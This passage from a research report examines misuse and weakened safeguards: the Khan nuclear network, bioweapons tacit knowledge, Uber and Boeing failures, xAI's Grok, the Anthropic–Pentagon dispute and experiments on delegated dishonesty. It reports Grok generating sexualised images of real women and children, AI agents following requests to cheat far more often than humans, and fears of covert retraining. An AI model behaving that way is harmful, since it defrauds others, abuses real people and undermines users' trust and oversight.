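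Khan became head of a Pakistani enrichment laboratory and bought much of what it needed from European companies. In the late 1980s his network began selling as well as buying, and it eventually supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya. Patriotism may explain why he stole the designs, but the later sales also made money for him and his middlemen. Pakistan's government said he had acted without its approval. In February 2004 Khan confessed on television, and the president pardoned him the next day. He later withdrew the confession and said the army had known about shipments to North Korea. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him directly, so the state's part in the trade is still disputed.

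Governments had missed earlier chances to stop Khan. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to leave Khan free so that it could watch him. During the 1980s the United States wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and it kept sending aid until 1990 despite strong evidence of a weapons programme.

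The network relied on business people and workshops in several countries. Some knew what they were supplying, but a Malaysian company that made parts for Libya said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003, Western governments that had penetrated the network diverted a ship carrying some of these parts. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later. It had spent an estimated $100 million but had no enrichment plant operating, and much of the equipment was still in its packing.

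### Skill, management and trust

Libya had bought designs, equipment and advice, but these were not enough. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to bioweapons* that a biological weapons programme can likewise gather the necessary information and expertise and still fail, because success also depends on intangible factors, the most important of which is tacit knowledge.

Some practical skills can be put into words, but only when people work side by side and one notices what the other is doing. Others are unconscious or too complex to explain, and a newcomer learns them through long collaboration. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, adds that a team has communal knowledge that no member fully possesses. If the team breaks up, each member keeps part of that knowledge, and the rest tends to be lost.

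Her best evidence comes from the Soviet programme. A Russian institute sent samples and detailed instructions for an anthrax weapon to a factory in Kazakhstan, but the staff there could not reproduce it. Scientists from the institute had to work alongside them on site, and adapting the process to the factory took another three years. The whole transfer took five years, even though both facilities served the same government and had good reason to cooperate. Similarly, in the early 2000s, the American nuclear weapons complex struggled to make a material for Trident warheads that it had produced before, because experienced staff had retired.

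Management determines whether people share such skills. Scientists learn faster when they can admit mistakes, move between teams and question their superiors. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer encouraged this at Los Alamos, where the United States designed its first atomic bombs. A secret programme under a violent leader tends to discourage it. Iraq's biological programme replaced experienced scientists with party loyalists, and Aum lost know-how when security fears made it move its work from Tokyo to a site near Mount Fuji. Freedom from interference doesn't guarantee good management. The head of South Africa's programme was largely free from interference and, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, used the programme's resources to enrich himself.

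In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel, who studies science and security at Arizona State University, similarly criticises threat assessments for counting materials and techniques while neglecting the social conditions in which people use them.

Comparing the cases lends the argument some support. Aum had money, buildings and years, and its biological attacks harmed nobody. If the FBI is right, one experienced scientist killed five people in a few weeks using his employer's laboratory. Khan sold broadly similar goods to Iran, North Korea and Libya, but Libya never enriched uranium, while the other two eventually did. Eden cites Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's finding that frightened scientists and officials in Libya and Iraq gave their rulers unrealistic accounts of progress. But Libya also started later and gave up sooner than Khan's other customers, so its management is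 not the only possible explanation.

Jacques Hymans, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, asked how the Soviet programme achieved anything if its management was so bad. He suggested that its size and fragmentation might have helped by giving scientists places to hide from Moscow. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that Soviet scientists were far from autonomous and that no single factor explains the outcome. She may be right, but a theory with many interacting factors can fit almost any result. Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, had hoped for a table comparing all the programmes on every factor. Ouagrham-Gormley thought a table might oversimplify them, but without one it is hard to tell which factors are necessary.

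Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts as successes only weapons that could cause mass casualties when delivered, which excludes the 2001 anthrax letters. Hymans objected that armies need precise, predictable weapons, but someone who wants to kill many people does not. He noted that the Sverdlovsk leak, which happened years before the Soviet Union completed its anthrax weapon, might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the city. The leak was an accident, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered, but it suggests that her standard for a finished weapon may be higher than an indiscriminate killer would need.

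### Whether new tools lower the barrier

Since the 1980s, commentators have repeatedly predicted that a new technology would let untrained people make biological weapons. The prediction made about AI is stronger, because a chatbot can answer questions as well as supply documents. Harvard's Belfer Center expects language models to help users solve problems in their work and to substitute for knowledge that once took decades of experience to gain.

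Brent and McKelvey (2025) challenge the tacit-knowledge argument most directly, in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They point to the Norwegian extremist who carried out complicated chemical work for the bomb he used in 2011. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 about producing a virus and judged the guidance accurate. They argue that what it takes to succeed in such projects can be put into words, so safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier give false reassurance.

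Both pieces of evidence have gaps. The Norwegian was working in chemistry, where Danzig had already found that written instructions are more useful than in biology. The conversations show that models can state the steps, but not that a novice could carry them out. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that AI instructions sometimes contain serious errors that a beginner would not recognise, and that even perfect instructions do not teach manual skill and need adapting to local conditions. Her point about errors weakens as models improve, but her point about manual skill does not, though an assistant that answers questions throughout the work might pass on some of the knowledge that people can put into words. Laboratory trials can test how much difference that makes.

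A harmful project also has more stages than a single experiment. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley criticises assessments that stop once someone has designed or obtained an agent, because each later stage requires different expertise and can ruin the work already done. One controversial influenza experiment took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, but the published article was eight pages long. By her argument, a tool that helps with one stage would barely reduce the overall difficulty. An AI that helped with every stage, or helped a small group coordinate them, would challenge her argument more seriously, and past programmes offer no evidence about such a tool.

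So far, terrorism experts mostly expect AI to have modest effects. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy West Point, finds limited evidence that generative AI significantly improves terrorists' operational capability. It notes that al-Qaida invested heavily in unconventional weapons research around 2000 but never demonstrated a serious capability. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* agrees that laboratories, skills and organisation remain major constraints, but cites assessments in which advanced models increasingly outperform highly trained experts at narrow tasks such as solving laboratory problems. Vogel's *AI and bio threat assessments* considers AI-assisted biological weapons a possible but distant concern.

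These judgements are based mainly on what attackers have done, and the warnings on what models can do, so both could be right for a time. Participants at an expert meeting in January 2026 said that tests were falling behind the models and that tacit knowledge made biological risk harder to assess (Federation of American Scientists, 2026).

The historical barrier also matters less for people who already have the skill. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters case needed no instructions, and an experienced scientist can check an AI's answers and use them. If AI mainly helps experts, evidence that novices still fail would be only partly reassuring.

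Public warnings may also affect motives. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaida's deputy leader, wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Asahara came to suspect that such statements were an American trick to make groups like his waste their time. Montgomery suggested that governments might let hostile groups waste their efforts. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagreed, because American intelligence has misjudged biological programmes and a project that fails in one setting may succeed in another.

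### Whom the safeguards trusted

The cases involve different parties, but in each the main safeguard relied on the good faith of the party that did the harm.

| Case | Who did the harm | Main safeguard | What it took on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | Outsiders | Criminal law and policing | That a religious organisation would not make weapons |
| Soviet programme | A state | A treaty without inspections | That governments would keep their promises |
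| Anthrax letters | Probably an insider | Security clearance | That a cleared scientist would stay reliable |
| Khan network | An insider, then suppliers and possibly a state | Workplace secrecy and export controls | That staff were loyal and buyers honest about their purposes |

Outsiders such as Aum had to acquire expertise from scratch, and Aum's biological attacks failed largely because it lacked skill. Insiders and states already had skilled people, equipment and a legitimate reason to use them, so keeping information from the public would have done little to stop Ivins, if he was guilty, or the Soviet government.

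Suppliers are hard to classify as users, staff, rivals or governments. A company that makes one component may not know what the finished machine is for, much as a chatbot may not be told the purpose of an email. Some of Khan's suppliers did know and sold anyway. Export controls put part of the responsibility on the seller, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks they can help even when they don't stop a programme. A buyer working in secret has to combine parts from several sources, and making them work together takes time and exposes gaps in the buyer's knowledge.

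A laboratory where colleagues share techniques freely and work without close supervision will probably do better science, but it also gives a disloyal member more opportunities for misuse. The secrecy and suspicion that crippled Aum and hampered the Soviet institutes would also damage a vaccine laboratory. Insider risk is therefore harder to reduce than outsider risk, because stronger barriers against outsiders usually hinder honest staff less.

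In all four cases, governments were supposed to stop the harm, but they often had reasons to hold back. Japanese police were wary of investigating a religious group, and the United States needed Pakistan as an ally. These competing priorities could let a cult make nerve gas or a smuggler sell nuclear technology even if nobody in government wanted that.

### Few cases and unnoticed attempts

Bleek knew of only two efforts outside governments to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon: Aum's, which failed, and the 2001 letters, which killed people. Even if these were two random draws from the same population, one success in two would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 1 and 99 per cent. The two efforts were also very different, so their average would mean little.

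The missing cases could bias the conclusions in either direction. The authorities did not notice Aum's early biological attacks, which might never have entered the record if the sarin attack had not led to mass arrests. Other groups may also have failed unnoticed, in which case success is rarer than it looks. People whom safeguards deterred at the outset leave even less trace, so the record understates what safeguards achieve. But a state that hides a working programme well will not appear in the record either. The Soviet Union concealed the extent of its programme for more than 15 years, and outsiders learned of it largely because people left.

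Much of the detail also comes from witnesses with a personal stake in the story. Aum's former leaders spoke after they were convicted, and the man who ran the cult's biological work refused to be interviewed. Defectors may exaggerate their importance, and Khan gave contradictory accounts. Danzig's team warned that even a study made years later had gaps, and that judging the cult's capabilities at the time would have been much harder.

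## Organisations that weakened safeguards under pressure

An organisation that means no harm can still remove a safeguard, or decide not to add one, to move faster, spend less or please a customer. Official investigations and court cases are the best sources on these decisions because investigators and judges can obtain internal documents that outsiders rarely see.

### Uber's test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent US agency, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

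| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.2 | It recognised that a collision was imminent and held back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow down gradually |
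| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this and trained its operators to watch for them, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them.

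Uber delayed braking by one second because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, though she received no alert to do so. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within Uber's braking limit, it did not brake hard even to soften the impact.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo explained that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to settle which system's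 commands took priority, which the companies could have done earlier.

These decisions left the operator as the main defence against a collision. Until autumn 2017 Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person. Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet had made recording simpler and that the change allowed it to run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

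The operator in Tempe had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. On the night of the crash, she looked down towards her phone for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but called it a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber seldom checked the videos of its operators, but it had already caught 18 others breaking its phone rule within a year, so a different operator might well have been looking away too.

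The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. The self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The case is good evidence that a weak organisation can undermine a working safeguard, but it provides less evidence about the role of competition. Uber's desire for more cars on the road suggests that it was in a hurry, but it gave technical reasons for restricting the brakes.

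### The 737 MAX

Commercial pressure is easier to trace in the design of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, which entered service in 2017. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people, and regulators grounded the model in March 2019. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) attributed the crashes to faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness among its managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration.

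The US House committee found that pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and hold to its production schedule, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots from older 737s without extra simulator training, which would make the 737 MAX cheaper to operate and so easier to sell, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*.

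The MAX therefore had to handle like its predecessor, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. Fortune (2020) reported that in each crash a single faulty sensor triggered MCAS, which then pushed the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing relied on pilots as the safeguard against such a fault, and assumed they would respond correctly in about four seconds. But in 2012, early in the aircraft's development, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and concluded that the result could be catastrophic. A realistic assumption would have suggested a need for a safer design or more training. Because more training would have weakened one of the aircraft's main selling points, Boeing had a financial reason to believe that pilots would respond quickly.

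CBS News noted that the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report without Republican staff, so its judgements about blame deserve some caution. But Boeing has acknowledged the central technical point, that its assumption about response times was wrong. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, complained that Boeing and the FAA had both found the aircraft's certification "compliant". If the certification was compliant, following the rules was not enough to expose the mistake.

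### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the phrase "normalisation of deviance" in a 1996 book on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. After earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for such damage, but the shuttles kept returning safely, and each time the engineers and managers judged a little more damage acceptable. Vaughan argued that they were mostly following their organisation's procedures, and that pressure to launch on schedule had shaped what counted as normal under those procedures.

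To apply the idea to another case, we need evidence that people had a standard, noticed departures from it and came to accept them because nothing bad had happened. Without that evidence, the phrase could describe any bad decision that came before an accident.

Uber's management fits this pattern only in part. The company dismissed nine of the 18 operators it caught using phones at the wheel and retrained the rest, so it did not accept the practice. It also switched off Volvo's braking and removed the second operator deliberately, not through gradual drift. Drug testing is a closer match, because Uber had a written policy but applied it only occasionally. The pattern may fit the operator best, since each glance at her phone that ended safely could have made the next one seem less risky.

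Boeing's four-second assumption is also a poor match, because the test pilot's slow response was a warning from early in development, before the aircraft had a record of safe flights that might have reassured people. A better example is a warning light that should have alerted pilots when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed. Boeing disclosed in 2019 that its engineers had found in 2017 that the light did not work on many of the aircraft. The company had judged that this did not affect safety and kept delivering the aircraft, planning to fix the light in a later software update.

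An organisation can catch gradual drift by regularly comparing its practice with its original standard. That would not have helped much with Uber's decision to use one operator. Somebody with the authority to stop that decision needed to challenge it at the time, and Uber had no safety manager to do so.

### Grok's image tool

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, to alter photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or nearly naked. Grok posted the results publicly, and some showed children. xAI had promoted Grok as less restricted than its competitors, and in 2025 it had added a "spicy" mode for sexual content to its image generator.

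On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image features on its platform to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could misuse the features, but paying users could still do so. Five days later, X announced that it would stop all Grok users on X from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. California's attorney general demanded in a letter that xAI stop creating and distributing such images. The British media regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened formal investigations into X.

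X announced the restriction within about three weeks of the first wave of requests, which suggests that the company could have introduced it earlier. Refusing to generate such images also takes little away from legitimate users, as Narayanan and Kapoor had argued. These events do not show why xAI released the tool without the restriction. Competition for users is a plausible reason, but so are carelessness and a sincere dislike of restrictions.

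### A customer that wanted fewer limits

Uber, Boeing and xAI left other people exposed to harm. The dispute between Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, and the US Department of Defense involved a safeguard meant to restrain the customer itself. Most of the undisputed facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

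American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic set looser terms for them than for the public. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At first, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

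In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every contract for AI services to include an "any lawful use" clause.

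The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier should not have an "operational veto" over lawful military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders had told him that officials would have to call them in real time to request an exception. A military commander would understandably object to that. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may decline the government's business, but creates operational uncertainty if it supplies an essential system and keeps control over its lawful uses.

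The Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the immediate disagreement was about who should decide, though a written limit would matter if the Pentagon's intentions changed.

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats contradicted each other, since they treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with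 it. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March.

### A limit that existed only on paper

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two limits, so, like the Biological Weapons Convention, they relied on a government to keep its word. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government version of Claude had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not intervene.

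The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. It later dropped this argument and said the danger was that Anthropic could secretly train future versions to behave differently. This is a real problem with AI models, because a buyer cannot tell from a model's weights how it has been trained to behave. The Pentagon would see it as sabotage if Anthropic trained a new Claude to refuse mass surveillance without disclosing this, though Anthropic might see the same training as a safeguard.

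Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government's views. She found no evidence that the company was likely to sabotage its models, but said the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. The day after the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and agencies later discussed working with the company on its newer Mythos model.

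Lin also found that the Pentagon had bypassed its own safeguards. The law it relied on requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but Hegseth sent Congress no such explanation. The Pentagon's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, who had no part in the contract talks. Instead, Michael, the government's negotiator, wrote the assessment within one business day of Hegseth's public announcement of the result. The rules were meant to ensure an independent check, though another assessor might have reached the same conclusion.

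### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon had made a second designation under another law, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears challenges to that law. This case has gone worse for the company, and in April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a fairly contained financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during an active conflict.

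Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of Anthropic could be enough reason to see a supply risk. Anthropic, by contrast, had cited that unpredictability as a reason for the military not to rely on Claude to make lethal decisions.

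The court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department considered necessary and permitted under the contract. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. Lin's ruling against the government-wide ban and the broader boycott by contractors still stood.

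Critics of the appeals ruling include Kevin Frazier, who argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary for key terms when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. It warned that the ruling would leave American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

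Whatever the courts decide, a single supplier's limits can only partly restrain a government that has alternatives. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. As in the race models, one developer's restraint achieves little if its rivals do not share it. Anthropic's refusal kept its own product out of the two disputed uses, at least on paper, but left open whether the Pentagon could use another company's model for them.

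### Pressure or ordinary error

One could object that people chose these cases after the fact. Suppose that nine in ten companies in an industry are under strong pressure to hurry. Even if pressure had no effect on safety, about nine in ten accidents would happen at those companies, and investigators who looked for pressure would nearly always find it. Engineers also misjudge risks when nobody is rushing them. The National reported that the House committee said no single failure or technical mistake caused the 737 MAX crashes, but several ordinary mistakes could combine to cause a crash even without pressure.

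To tell whether pressure or ordinary error better explains weakened safeguards, researchers would have to choose organisations before knowing which would have accidents. They would record how much pressure each one faced and how often it weakened a comparable safeguard. If, for example, 12 of 40 hurried projects weakened one, compared with 4 of 40 similar but unhurried projects, pressure would be a likely cause. If the rates were about equal, ordinary error would be the better explanation. The sample would have to include projects that weakened a safeguard but had no accident, which accident investigators rarely see.

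The direction of the mistakes is also evidence of whether commercial pressure caused them. Ordinary errors should sometimes add unnecessary delay or expense, while errors caused by commercial pressure should mostly save time or money. The known errors at Uber and Boeing tended to save time or money. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because crash investigators don't look for places where the company was too careful.

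Cruise tested self-driving cars in the same period and kept two people in each, so Uber's choice was not inevitable, though Cruise may have been under less pressure. Boeing had built a similar version of MCAS for a military tanker, and that version compared readings from two sensors, so the company knew how to build the safer design. But the tanker had a different customer with different requirements, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of competition with Airbus.

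The Pentagon dispute is the clearest comparison over time. The Pentagon worked with Anthropic under the two limits for more than a year and recorded no supply-chain concern. Then its contracting policy changed, and within months it threatened the company over the same limits. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions during the negotiations, which is good evidence that a powerful customer's demands can weaken safeguards even at a company willing to refuse some of them. But the details are public only because Anthropic refused and went to court, and a supplier that quietly accepted every demand would have left no such record.

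## Experiments with human participants

Experimenters can randomly assign people to different situations and compare what they do. This helps separate the effects of pressure from ordinary error, which accident investigators struggle to do because they can't choose which companies come under pressure. Researchers have run such experiments on competition, on how people behave when a machine acts for them, and on how much AI helps someone who lacks a skill.

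### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked pairs of online volunteers to play rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in that round. Against a rival who chose Safe, a player earned 2.4 points for Unsafe and 1 for Safe; against a rival who chose Unsafe, a player earned 2 and 0.6. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players did not know which round would be the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each.

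Choosing Unsafe risked a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer one. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. In the 90 per cent group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

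For a nine-round race, these rules give the following average earnings in points:

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

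A player who chooses Unsafe in just one round beats a rival who never does, and earns well at every level of risk. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player earns more by doing the same than by staying Safe, although both players then end up with very little in the 90 per cent group.

Before collecting their data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They also expected players' willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe about equally often in the 60 and 90 per cent groups, even though always choosing Unsafe is far worse for a player at 90 per cent. The researchers added the 10 per cent group afterwards to test their model's prediction that differences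 would be larger at low risk. From the second round on, players in that group did not differ significantly from those in the other two.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. For example, a player who is level with the opponent and has just chosen Safe might choose Unsafe half the time if the opponent had also chosen Safe. The estimates imply that the same player would choose Unsafe about 65 per cent of the time if the opponent had chosen Unsafe. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to keep doing so.

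The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step behind raised a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57 per cent. That result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way. Earlier experiments on contests give the idea some support, since participants often took more risks when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took most of the prize.

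Fernández Domingos and Han interpret the pattern as fear of falling behind. But they did not measure fear, and a calm player who worked out the sums in the table would also have reason to match an unsafe rival. They acknowledge that their main findings came from exploratory analysis and don't establish that one move caused the next. Their simulation, in which players follow one of four simple strategies, roughly reproduced how often people chose Unsafe at each level of risk. None of these strategies depends on who is ahead, so the simulation does not test the finding about falling behind.

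Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much less risk people would have taken without one. The danger also fell on the player who created it, whereas rivals share it in the formal race models. People might be more or less careful with a stranger's safety than with their own earnings, and this game doesn't show which. It does suggest that making a developer bear the consequences of its own risks may not be enough to make it cautious, at least if the players' indifference between 60 and 90 per cent carries over to people with more at stake and more time to think.

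### Leaving the dishonest part to a machine

People who want a dishonest result may prefer not to bring it about themselves. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether AI makes this easier. Most used a standard task in which a participant sees a die roll in private and reports the number, earning one US cent for a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. Over ten rolls, an honest person earns about 35 cents and someone who always reports a 6 earns 60. The sums are tiny, but earlier research found that cheating in this task predicts behaviour such as fare dodging on public transport.

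In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to report them. The honesty of those who used the machine depended heavily on how they gave the instructions.

| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll in person | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
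| Examples | Chose one of three sets of sample reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| A goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use the machine. About half did, whichever method they were offered, and their honesty was almost the same as in the first experiment.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that people are uncomfortable seeing themselves as liars. Someone who tells a machine to report a 6 whenever the die shows a 1 has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can avoid thinking about how the machine will produce it. This explanation doesn't account for the drop in honesty when people wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected.

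The available options may also have contributed. Two of the three sets of examples involved some cheating, so a person who chose carelessly would usually have chosen a dishonest one. Most of the dial's seven settings gave some weight to profit, and a participant who moved it one notch may not have thought of that as cheating. However, when the researchers checked how people understood the choices, a separate group mostly predicted correctly what a machine would do with each set of examples, and different labels on the dial gave similar results.

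These experiments suggest that people's honesty depends partly on the interface, so a developer that trusts its users because they are honest in person could misjudge how they behave through its product. In the risk chain for misuse, the share of people who want to do harm would then change with the technology. However, the evidence concerns petty cheating, and people who would take an extra 25 cents from an experimenter may have nothing in common with people who would poison a water supply. The evidence applies more directly to commercial misconduct, where, for example, a manager can tell an AI agent to raise revenue without mentioning the customers it might mislead.

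### Obedient agents

Most people now instruct AI in ordinary language, as they would a colleague. Köbis and colleagues therefore asked 390 participants to write instructions for the die-roll task, some for a human agent and some for an AI. Participants described about a quarter of the instructions as asking for some cheating. They did not ask the AI to cheat significantly more often than they asked people.

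The researchers recruited 975 people to act as human agents and paid them for following instructions. They gave the same instructions to GPT-4 and later to GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both humans and AI models nearly always obeyed a request to be honest. When told to cheat as much as possible, the AI models complied about 95 per cent of the time in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in a later tax experiment, while the human agents complied about 25 to 40 per cent of the time across the two. The result held when the researchers gave the AI models instructions written for people and gave people instructions written for the AI models.

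If 25 people in 100 ask an agent to cheat fully, human agents who comply a third of the time would cheat for about eight of them, and AI agents that comply 95 per cent of the time would cheat for about 24. Cheating would triple even though people were no more willing to ask for it. Employees who refuse improper orders are a safeguard that few organisations write down, and an organisation that replaces them with software can remove that safeguard without intending to.

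The researchers also tried to make the models refuse. They wrote a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting die rolls. They placed each message either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the participant's request. All the messages reduced cheating in the die-roll task, and the ban at the end of the request worked best. GPT-4, the oldest model, was the easiest to restrain. Köbis and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the newer models more strongly to please their users.

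A ban on one specific act is hard to use widely, because somebody other than the person who wants to cheat has to foresee the act and write the ban. In the experiment, the researchers added the ban and the participants could not remove it. But a company that sets up its own agents controls their instructions, so managers who want the dishonest result can leave the ban out.

In the tax experiment, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, with a 35 per cent tax going to the Red Cross. Cheating therefore took money from a charity that most of them said they supported. Participants instructing an AI intended to declare 82.9 per cent of their income on average, compared with 85.0 per cent for those instructing a person. The difference was statistically significant but small. The outright ban was again the most effective message, while the specific statement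 about honesty had no detectable effect when it was in the standing instructions.

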